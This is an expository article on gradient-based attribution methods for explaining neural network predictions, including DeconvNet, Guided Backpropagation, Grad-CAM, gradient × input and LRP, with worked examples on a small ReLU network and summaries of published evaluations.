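# Thresholded gradient attribution methods for explaining neural network predictions

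## What does a network's gradient say about its prediction?

Gradient attribution methods are techniques for explaining the output of a neural network. A network takes in an array of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns a score for each thing the image might show. For one input and one of those scores, an attribution method assigns every input feature a number meant to measure how much that feature mattered to that score. The numbers form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the original image.

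Gradient methods assign a number to each pixel by sending a signal backward through the network, starting from the prediction score. The simplest method sends the ordinary gradient of calculus. DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) discard part of the signal on the way, which tends to give cleaner pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, traces the main difference between these three methods and the ordinary gradient to one small operation in the middle of the network.

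### From an input to a logit, and back

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the results, and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation, z. A nonlinearity then turns z into the activation, a, which goes on to the next layer. Without some nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Most of what follows uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A unit is active if its activation is positive and inactive otherwise.

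Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's answers are mostly right. After that, the weights stay fixed. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one number per class, the logit, which can be negative. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Running an input through the network from first layer to last is called the forward pass.

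Image networks use two more kinds of layer. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a feature such as an edge produces the same response wherever it occurs. Each output is still a weighted sum, but many of the weights are shared and many others are zero. Max-pooling divides an array into small patches and keeps only the largest value in each, so a patch holding 2, 5, 1 and 3 becomes 5.

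The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the chosen logit and works back toward the input, multiplying by the weights along the way and adding up, at each unit, what arrives from the layer above. The sum at a unit's output is the backward signal R, the rate at which the logit changes when that unit's activation changes. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but for an explanation the weights stay fixed and the signal continues to the pixels.

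Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the result as a sum over paths. Every route from an input feature to the logit contributes the product of the weights along it, times the slope of each nonlinearity it crosses. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where its input is negative. A route therefore counts in full if every unit on it is active, and for nothing if even one is inactive. As an instruction for the backward pass, this gives the vanilla ReLU rule:

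R passes through a ReLU unchanged where a > 0, and becomes 0 where a = 0.

Whether R gets through does not depend on its sign or size. The modified methods replace only this rule.

The other layers involve no such choice. A convolution sends the signal back through the same grid of weights, flipped. Max-pooling sends all of it to the position that held the largest value, so in the patch above, the 5 receives everything and the 2, 1 and 3 receive nothing. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) found that DeconvNet handles both layers as the ordinary gradient does and differs only at the ReLU.

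### A network small enough to work by hand

The example network has two input features, x₁ and x₂, four ReLU units, a single logit and no biases. Its input is (2, 1). The last column of the table shows the backward signal that remains after each ReLU.

| Unit | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | z | a | Output weight (= R) | Signal after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
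| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the forward pass, the third unit has a pre-activation of −2 + 1 = −1, so its ReLU outputs zero. The logit is 2·2 − 1·3 + 3·0 + 0.5·1 = 1.5.

On the backward pass, each unit's R is simply its output weight, since only one layer separates it from the logit. The third unit has the largest R of the four, 3, and the ReLU blocks all of it because the unit is inactive. The second unit's signal is negative, and it passes. What is left travels down the input weights:

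- for x₁: 2·1 + (−1)·1 + 0·(−1) + 0.5·0 = 1
- for x₂: 2·0 + (−1)·1 + 0·1 + 0.5·1 = −0.5

The gradient is (1, −0.5), which is the network's gradient map for this input. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when one feature changes slightly and the other stays fixed. For example, raising only x₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the logit from 1.5 to 1.6, and raising only x₂ from 1 to 1.1 lowers it from 1.5 to 1.45.

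The check is exact because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay active, the logit here is x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the gradient consists of the two coefficients. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes such a network as a collection of linear models, each of which applies to its own neighbourhood of inputs. In this network, the boundary is x₁ = x₂. When x₂ exceeds x₁, unit 3 becomes active, and for positive inputs the logit becomes −2x₁ + 2.5x₂, so both coefficients change sign.

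### Where gradient maps came from

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using gradients to explain classifiers of any type, before they were used this way on large image networks. It defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and the magnitude shows by how much.

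Their most convincing test used a classifier (a Gaussian process, not a neural network) trained to predict which of 6,512 compounds cause mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten known to make molecules mutagenic were near the top, and the five known to counteract them were at the very bottom. The individual gradients also revealed an exception that was not visible in the averages. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are an exception. Although nobody had given the classifier this rule, its gradients for epoxides were just below zero for almost all steroids and positive for almost all other compounds.

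Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance, and observed that the gradient gives the best linear approximation to a deep network near a given image. A colour pixel has three gradient values, one each for red, green and blue, and they used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. They called the result a saliency map, and it takes a single backward pass to compute. The name is still used, though some writers now apply it to every kind of attribution map.

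They also took the gradient of the logit, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had used the probability. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, so using the logit keeps the explanation to the class in question. With two classes, the gradient of the probability P equals P(1 − P) times the difference between the two logits' gradients. At P = 0.99, P(1 − P) is about 0.01, so a confident prediction can have an almost flat probability while its logit is steep.

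Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a contest for drawing boxes around objects, which gives a rough check on whether large gradients fall on the object. They used the most and least salient pixels to seed a colour-based segmentation and put a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the method failed 46.4 percent of the time, against 29.9 percent for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without any boxes, although the segmentation step also contributed to the result.

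### Sensitivity is not contribution

A gradient map measures how sensitive the logit is to a small change in each feature. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know each feature's contribution instead, meaning how much of the score it supplied. Sensitivity and contribution can rank features in opposite orders.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with an investment example. Suppose a model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but explaining where the final capital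 came from requires the contributions. Ancona and colleagues call attributions of sensitivity local and attributions of contribution global. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the distinction and recommends comparing methods only with others of the same kind.

In the investment model, multiplying each sensitivity by the amount invested gives the contribution. In a network with nonlinearities, sensitivity and contribution differ more, and can even have opposite signs. A simple way to measure a contribution, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, is to set a single feature to zero and record how far the logit drops. In the four-unit network, setting x₂ to zero changes the logit from 1.5 to 2, a contribution of −0.5, which happens to match the gradient. Setting x₁ to zero changes the logit from 1.5 to 2.5, a contribution of −1, even though the gradient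 for x₁ was +1.

Neither number is a mistake. As x₁ falls from 2, the logit at first falls with it, just as the gradient predicts, and reaches 0.5 at x₁ = 1. At that point the third unit switches on, with its output weight of 3, and from there the logit climbs by 2 for every further unit that x₁ loses. A small reduction in x₁ hurts the score and its complete removal helps. The gradient at (2, 1) carries no trace of the third unit, because the ReLU had blocked it. (Occlusion has an arbitrary element of its own. It treats zero as "absent", and in a photograph zero may just mean black.)

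*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a car detector's gradient map shows which changes to the picture would raise or lower the "car" score, but not why the detector sees a car there in the first place. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The flower pixels may well have large gradients, since changing them to reveal more of the rooster would raise the score. But yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster, so a viewer who took the bright regions of the map as the network's reasons would be mistaken.

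The opposite error occurs when a feature decides the outcome but has a gradient of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribute this to places where the score is locally flat. Baehrens and colleagues had earlier encountered it with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class. Horizontal position alone determines the class, but the class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. The four-unit network also has a flat region. At the input (−1, −2), all four units are inactive, so the logit is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0).

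*Full-Gradient Representation* shows that no attribution map can both reflect purely local sensitivity and account for the score as a whole. The paper derives this general result from the fact that a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a bias), while a map has only D values.

### What people use the maps for

People most often want an attribution map because they suspect that a classifier is right for the wrong reason. In a well-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that an image classifier with excellent test scores identified horses largely by a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had this tag. The researchers spotted the tag in heatmaps and confirmed its effect by editing images. Removing it greatly weakened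 the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps came from a different technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the classifier was not a neural network, so the case illustrates why such maps are useful better than it supports gradient maps in particular.

Similar worries are common in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) lists diagnostic models that used text markers, chest drains or surgical skin marks instead of signs of disease. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient maps of correctly classified patients highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the film. The paper treats the wires, tubes and writing only as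 possible shortcuts, which seems right. A large gradient on a wire shows only that the score would respond to a change there, as it might to a change in the flowers in front of the rooster.

Plain gradient maps are still used, and not only for photographs. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that sorts elliptic curves into two classes from a list of numbers, one for each prime. Its gradients were noise after the first round of training, but by the seventh they had concentrated on the small primes, where the two classes differ.

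A planted shortcut provides a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, Birchfield (2026) trains a small network to tell cats from automobiles. Every automobile picture in the training set has a white square painted in the top left corner. The network scores 98 percent on test images with the square and 63 percent on images without it, so it depends on the square. On marked images, the brightest point of the gradient map falls inside the square 96 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for a network that never saw the square in training.

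The shortcut network's map still peaks in the corner on 56 percent of clean images, where the corner holds nothing unusual. Birchfield counts this as a partial success because the network relies on that corner whether or not anything is in it. We would also expect a measure of sensitivity to peak there, since painting the empty corner white would change the score a great deal, even though the corner has no square contributing to the score now.

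## How do DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation change the backward pass?

At each ReLU, the ordinary backward pass passes the signal back only if the unit was active on the forward pass. DeconvNet instead passes it back only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation requires both conditions. All three methods handle weighted sums, convolutions and max-pooling the same way.

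### Three rules for one ReLU

The indicator function 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. R is the signal that arrives at the ReLU's output from above, and T is the signal that continues downward from its input.

| Method | Signal that continues downward |
|---|---|
| Gradient | T = 1[a > 0] · R |
| DeconvNet | T = 1[R > 0] · R |
| Guided Backpropagation | T = 1[a > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R |

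DeconvNet applies the ReLU function to the backward signal R, giving max(0, R). All three rules pass a positive signal through an active unit and block a negative signal at an inactive one. Only the gradient rule passes a negative signal through an active unit, and only DeconvNet's rule passes a positive signal through an inactive one.

Guided Backpropagation is the standard backward pass with an extra filter on the sign of the signal. DeconvNet also filters by sign, but it doesn't check activations as the standard pass does. Summaries sometimes omit this difference. For example, Sarpong and Commey describe both methods as the standard pass with an extra sign filter.

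Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, fold the three rules into one formula:

T = h(R) · g′(z)

Here g′(z) is the slope of g at the unit's pre-activation. Each of h and g is either the identity, which returns its input unchanged, or the ReLU.

| Method | h | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | identity | ReLU |
| DeconvNet | ReLU | identity |
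| Guided Backpropagation | ReLU | ReLU |

If g is the ReLU, its slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, as in the ordinary gradient. If g is the identity, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the rule does not depend on the forward pass. The function h acts on the signal itself and is not part of the chain rule, so a map computed with h = ReLU is generally not the derivative of the logit. Guided Backpropagation still gives the true gradient if no negative signal reaches an active unit. DeconvNet is guaranteed to give it only if, in addition, no positive signal reaches an inactive unit. In a network without ReLUs, the three methods are identical.

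### The four-unit network again

The small network from before has both kinds of disagreement at the input (2, 1). The last three columns show what each rule passes back.

| Unit | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | a | R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
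| **Map** | | | | **(1, −0.5)** | **(−1, 3.5)** | **(2, 0.5)** |

Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only at unit 2. That unit is active and has an output weight of −1, so it lowers the score by 3. Both features feed it with a weight of 1, so blocking its backward signal removes a contribution of −1 from each feature's value. The value for x₁ rises from 1 to 2, and the value for x₂ rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The sign changes for x₂ because its negative gradient came only from unit 2, and its small positive effect through unit 4 remains.

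DeconvNet also blocks unit 2, but it lets through the 3 at unit 3, which is inactive and adds nothing to the score. Multiplying that signal by the unit's weights of −1 and 1 subtracts 3 from the value for x₁ and adds 3 to the value for x₂, so most of the 3.5 that DeconvNet assigns to x₂ comes from an inactive unit. The −1 for x₁ shows that these maps can contain negative numbers. The rules remove negative signals at ReLUs, but the last step down to the input multiplies by weights of either sign, and no ReLU follows it.

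The earlier test, which set each feature to zero, showed that both features lowered the score. Neither modified map agrees with this result. Guided Backpropagation gives both features a positive value.

Other inputs bring out a stranger property of DeconvNet.

| Input | Logit | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 3.5) | (2, 0.5) |
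| (1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 2.5) | (−1, 3.5) | (−1, 3.5) |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 3.5) | (0, 0) |

DeconvNet returns the same map for every input, even (−1, −2), where every unit is off. Its rule uses only the weights and the signal passed down from the layer above, and neither depends on the input. This holds for a ReLU network of any depth if it has no max-pooling. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) also note in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that without pooling layers, the method shows features that are salient on average and cannot explain an individual image.

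They also suggest that DeconvNet's rule could help a map capture a whole object instead of scattered local details, because max(0, R) changes continuously. With the gradient, a unit either passes the signal or blocks it, so the map can jump when a unit switches on, as it does here between (2, 1) and (1, 2). However, DeconvNet's rule does not tie the size of the map's values to the size of the score. It discards negative evidence and does not rescale what is left from layer to layer, so a few large signals can dominate the final map.

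### What blocking a negative signal loses

The usual criticism of both methods is that they miss evidence against a class. For example, if the logit is −ReLU(x) and x is positive, the gradient is −1 but both methods return 0. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists this as a limitation, though anyone who wants to see only the evidence in favour might accept it.

But stacked layers can also make the rules lose evidence in favour. Take one feature and two ReLU units in a row:

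A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(3 − A), logit = −B

At x = 1, A is 1, B is 2 and the logit is −2. Unit B lowers the score, and A suppresses B. Raising x to 2 brings B down to 1 and lifts the logit to −1, so x helps. The gradient agrees:

1. The signal at B's output is −1. B is active, so it passes.
2. The weight from A to B is −1, so the signal at A's output is (−1) · (−1) = +1.
3. A is active too, so the signal passes, and x receives +1.

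DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation set the −1 at B to zero before it reaches the second negative weight, which would have made it positive again, so x receives 0. Removing x would lower the logit from −2 to −3, so the correct attribution is +1, whether it measures sensitivity or contribution.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar network to argue for DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input. The network's output is 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), so each input raises the output by lowering h. When both inputs are 1, h is 0 and the ordinary gradient is also zero, because a small change in either input has no effect. When the inputs are 0.3 and 0.2, h is active and the gradient for each input is +1, but the modified rules still return 0.

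*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of Guided Backpropagation to explain how a network tells which way up a photograph is. It describes a pixel as prominent only if some path connects it to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The only path in the example above fails this condition because it has two negative links. The condition is necessary for a positive value but not sufficient, because each unit adds up its incoming signals before the sign check. If a unit receives +1 along one connection and −3 along another, then R = −2, which the check sets to zero, so the +1 is lost.

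How much a map loses also depends on which ReLUs the software changes. Many image networks end in a few fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two versions of both methods, one that changes every ReLU and one that changes only those in the convolutional layers. If B were in a fully connected layer and A in a convolutional one, the second version would let the −1 pass through B, and x would again receive +1.

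People still use Guided Backpropagation and tend to describe its output as positive evidence. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), a study of heart recordings from people with an abnormal electrical pathway, uses the method to focus on features that positively influence the network. The resulting map would omit any stretch of the recording that raised the score only by reducing the activation of a unit that lowers the score.

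### Where the rules came from

DeconvNet did not start out as a method for explaining classifications. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what excites a unit deep inside an image network. People could already display the filters of the first layer as small pictures, because their weights apply directly to pixels, but the filters of later layers apply to other units' activations. Zeiler and Fergus ran an image through the network, chose one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and sent the result back down. At each layer they took three steps:

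1. **Unpool.** Nothing can undo max-pooling exactly, so the forward pass records where each maximum was, in what they call switches. The returning signal goes to the recorded position, and the rest of the patch gets zeros.
2. **Rectify.** Replace negative values with zero.
3. **Filter.** Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

A DeconvNet picture is specific to an image because of the switches, which the four-unit network lacks. The switches send the signal where the ordinary gradient would, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out.

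Zeiler and Fergus rectified the backward signal because they were using it to reconstruct activations. Every feature map in their network has passed through a ReLU and so contains no negative values, and they reasoned that a valid reconstruction should not contain any either. This makes sense if the signal estimates the activations in the layer below, but it gives no reason to rectify a rate of change, which can meaningfully be negative. People later applied the same rule starting from a class logit and read the result as an explanation, although the original justification does not apply to that use.

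The method worked well for its original purpose. The pictures showed corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The projections for one fifth-layer feature showed that it responded to grass in the background of the nine image patches that activated it most, which had seemed to have little in common. Pictures of the first two layers of an earlier, prize-winning network also revealed faults, including artifacts from sampling the image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels, halved the step between filter positions from 4 to 2, and got a more accurate classifier.

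They checked the pictures by sliding a grey square over three test images. When the square covered the region shown in a feature's picture, that feature's activity dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the feature responds to that region, though three images is a small sample.

Guided Backpropagation came from an attempt to build networks without max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built networks entirely from convolutions, shrinking the arrays by moving some filters two positions at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best all-convolutional network had an error of 9.08 percent, compared with 9.74 percent for the original version with pooling. They then wanted to see what a larger network of this kind had learned, but without max-pooling, it had no switches to record.

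Without switches, DeconvNet needs no image, so its pictures should show the learned features themselves. This worked for the first three layers, but in higher layers the method produced no sharp, recognizable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attributed this to invariance, since a unit that responds to a dog in many poses has no single pattern to reconstruct. The picture has to start from a particular image, and the record of which ReLUs were active can supply that information in place of the switches. Guided Backpropagation therefore keeps DeconvNet's check on the sign of the signal and adds the gradient's check on activations. Its name refers to the extra guidance that the signal from higher layers gives to ordinary backpropagation.

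To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 × 2 max-pooling to the trained network to give DeconvNet its switches. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and Guided Backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged all of these results by eye. A clean picture was a reasonable goal for seeing which pattern a unit responds to, but it is weak evidence that the pixels in it explain a decision. They also note that neither method computes a true gradient, only an "imputed" version.

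### Mixing the rules

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation differ from the gradient in several small choices, and it was unclear which choice produced the sharp pictures. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) separately varied whether a reversed network used the pooling switches or put each signal at the centre of its patch, whether it used the forward record of active ReLUs, and whether it rectified the backward signal. Of the eight possible combinations, one is the gradient, one is DeconvNet, and one is Guided Backpropagation, which they named DeSaliNet.

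On a photograph of a trilobite, only the four versions that rectified the backward signal recovered the edges of the image. Adding the record of active ReLUs made the result considerably sharper, while adding the switches helped only slightly. The version with rectification and the ReLU record but no switches was arguably crisper than DeconvNet with its switches. The sharpness therefore comes mainly from rectifying the backward signal, which Zeiler and Fergus had done to keep their reconstructions non-negative.

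Sharpness is a poor guide to how much image information a method uses, though. The switches improve the look of the maps less than the record of active ReLUs does, but they hold more information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained separate networks to reconstruct the input from the original network's output plus the switches, the ReLU record, or both. The reconstruction error was 36 percent lower with the switches alone than with the ReLU record alone, and using both cut the error by another 15 percent.

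Neither the pooling switches nor the record of active ReLUs stores how strongly any unit responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare these records to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Phase is the position of each wave's crests, and amplitude is their height. If you keep the phases and randomize the amplitudes, the outlines in the image remain recognizable. Switches and active ReLUs likewise preserve where things are, and rectification keeps the signal's sign consistent with the activations.

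Their most damaging experiment varied the starting point of the backward pass while keeping the switches and the record of active ReLUs from one image fixed. They started from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit picked at random, or from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially when the starting layer was deep. This undercuts the original use of DeconvNet, in which Zeiler and Fergus displayed each feature on images chosen because they excited it strongly. The choice of image already revealed much about the feature, so the backward pass may have added little that was specific to it. The architecture also produces some of the apparent focus. A unit in a middle layer receives input from only part of the image, so its picture is confined to that part regardless of what the network has learned.

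Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that gradient maps, like those from DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, hardly change with the class. Nie and colleagues later found that gradient maps do change considerably, while maps from the other two methods hardly change. They argued that the modified backward rules in DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation partly recover the input image.

The maps could still help find whatever object is in the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the main object, using each map to seed GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background by colour. AlexNet and VGG-16 are image classifiers of the period. Accuracy is the percentage of pixels assigned correctly. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true shapes, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

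| Map used as the seed | AlexNet: accuracy | AlexNet: overlap | VGG-16: accuracy | VGG-16: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.8 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 56.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation (DeSaliNet) | 82.3 | 55.6 | 83.3 | 56.3 |
| DeconvNet | 75.9 | 48.3 | 76.5 | 48.2 |

A blurry blob that was the same for every photograph scored 79.0 and 46.3. DeconvNet did about as well as the blob, with lower accuracy and slightly higher overlap. Guided Backpropagation did no better than the gradient overall, despite its much sharper maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map than with one that traces outlines and leaves holes inside them. They may be right, but the test gives no evidence that the sharper map locates the object better.

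### Adding the class back: Guided Grad-CAM

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" looks almost the same as the one for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by multiplying the map by a second one that is blurry but depends on the class.

The blurry map, Grad-CAM, comes from the last convolutional layer, where each filter has produced a small array of activations, or feature map, over the image. For feature map k, the method averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions to get a single weight, αₖ. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

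Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where the activations are 1 and 6, the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which becomes 0. The gradients are ordinary gradients, computed without a modified ReLU rule.

For AlexNet and VGG-16, the result is a grid of 14 × 14 values. Guided Grad-CAM smoothly enlarges this grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. The grid removes the dog, while the Guided Backpropagation map supplies the cat's stripes and pointed ears. Selvaraju and colleagues say that using DeconvNet instead of Guided Backpropagation gives similar results but with more artifacts and noise.

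In one test, 43 online workers saw maps for images containing two kinds of object and chose which of the two each map depicted. They were right 44 percent of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53 percent with DeconvNet. DeconvNet's maps were therefore better at showing the class, although they are less attractive. Multiplying either method's maps by Grad-CAM maps raised the figure to 61 percent, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

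Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches in 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.261 for the product of the two. Adding fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse map made the picture more informative to look at, but hardly improved its agreement with what the network responds to, at least at the scale of a patch.

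The Grad-CAM paper also tested the modified ReLU rules in place of the true gradient in Grad-CAM, measuring how often a box drawn from the map missed the object. The error was 59.7 percent with the true gradient, 59.1 percent with Guided Backpropagation's rule and 84.0 percent with DeconvNet's. Guided Backpropagation's rule reduced the error slightly but made the maps less specific to the class.

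Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it cannot restore anything Guided Backpropagation left out. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it therefore inherits the effects of discarding negative signals. If a feature helps the class only by suppressing a unit that lowers the class score, Guided Backpropagation gives the feature 0, and the product is 0 whatever value Grad-CAM gives that part of the image.

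## What changes when the gradient is multiplied by the input?

Gradient × input keeps the ordinary backward pass and adds one step at the end. It multiplies each entry of the gradient map by the value of the feature it belongs to:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the four-unit network, the gradient of the logit f at the input (2, 1) is (1, −0.5). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the scores 2 · 1 = 2 and 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5. Their sum is 1.5, which equals the logit.

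Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input made gradient maps look much better. They also interpreted the product as an estimate of how far the logit would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope at the current input stays constant along the way.

The estimate is right for both features together, because setting them both to zero lowers the logit by 1.5, to 0. But it is badly wrong for x₁ alone, where the estimated change is a fall of 2, while setting x₁ to zero in the earlier test raised the logit by 1.

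No pair of scores can match all three removals. Scores that match the two single removals, −1 and −0.5, add up to −1.5, which doesn't match the joint removal. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input and several related methods can match the effect of removing each set of features only if the network behaves linearly.

### Why the scores add up to the logit

A method has the property of completeness if its scores sum to the logit, or to the difference between the logit and its value at some reference input. Wang and colleagues list "conservative" and "summation-to-delta" as other names for it. Gradient × input has this property in any ReLU network without biases, and the proof, which Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, give in two lines, rests on what happens when the whole input grows or shrinks:

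1. Multiply every feature by a positive number λ. Without biases, every pre-activation in the first layer grows by the same factor.
2. A ReLU preserves the factor, since max(0, λz) = λ · max(0, z). Max-pooling preserves it too, since the largest value in a patch remains the largest. The factor therefore reaches the logit intact, and f(λx) = λf(x).
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to λ. The left side gives Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at λx, and the right side gives f(x).
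4. Set λ = 1. The scores sum to f(x).

In the four-unit network, doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the logit to 3. The network isn't linear, but its gradient × input scores add up to the logit at every input where the gradient exists. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when the network is linear is therefore too strict.

The first step of the proof fails when units have biases, because biases do not scale with the input. Suppose the first unit has a bias of −1. Its pre-activation at (2, 1) falls from 2 to 1, and the logit falls from 1.5 to 2 · 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. The same units are active, so the gradient is still (1, −0.5). The scores are therefore still 2 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5 rather than to the new logit of −0.5.

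The missing −2 is the bias, −1, times the backward signal at the first unit, 2. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* generalizes this correction by treating each bias as an input. It multiplies each bias by the logit's gradient with respect to that bias and adds the products to the feature scores. The total is exact again, but part of it belongs to units inside the network instead of pixels.

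### When LRP and DeepLIFT give the same map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the technique behind the heatmaps that exposed the source tag on the horse pictures, looks quite different at first. It starts with the logit itself and splits it among the units below in proportion to what each one supplied. The version called ε-LRP uses this rule:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · rⱼ

Here r is a unit's share, called its relevance, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the pre-activation of unit j with its bias included. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero.

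In the original four-unit network, the units contribute 4, −3, 0 and 0.5 to the logit of 1.5, so those are their relevances. The first unit passes its 4 to x₁. The second unit received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it divides its −3 in the same ratio, passing −2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The fourth passes its 0.5 to x₂. So x₁ gets 4 − 2 = 2 and x₂ gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, the same scores as gradient × input. Each unit's relevance also equals its activation times its backward signal, which is gradient × input one layer up. Researchers use the same product on activations inside language models.

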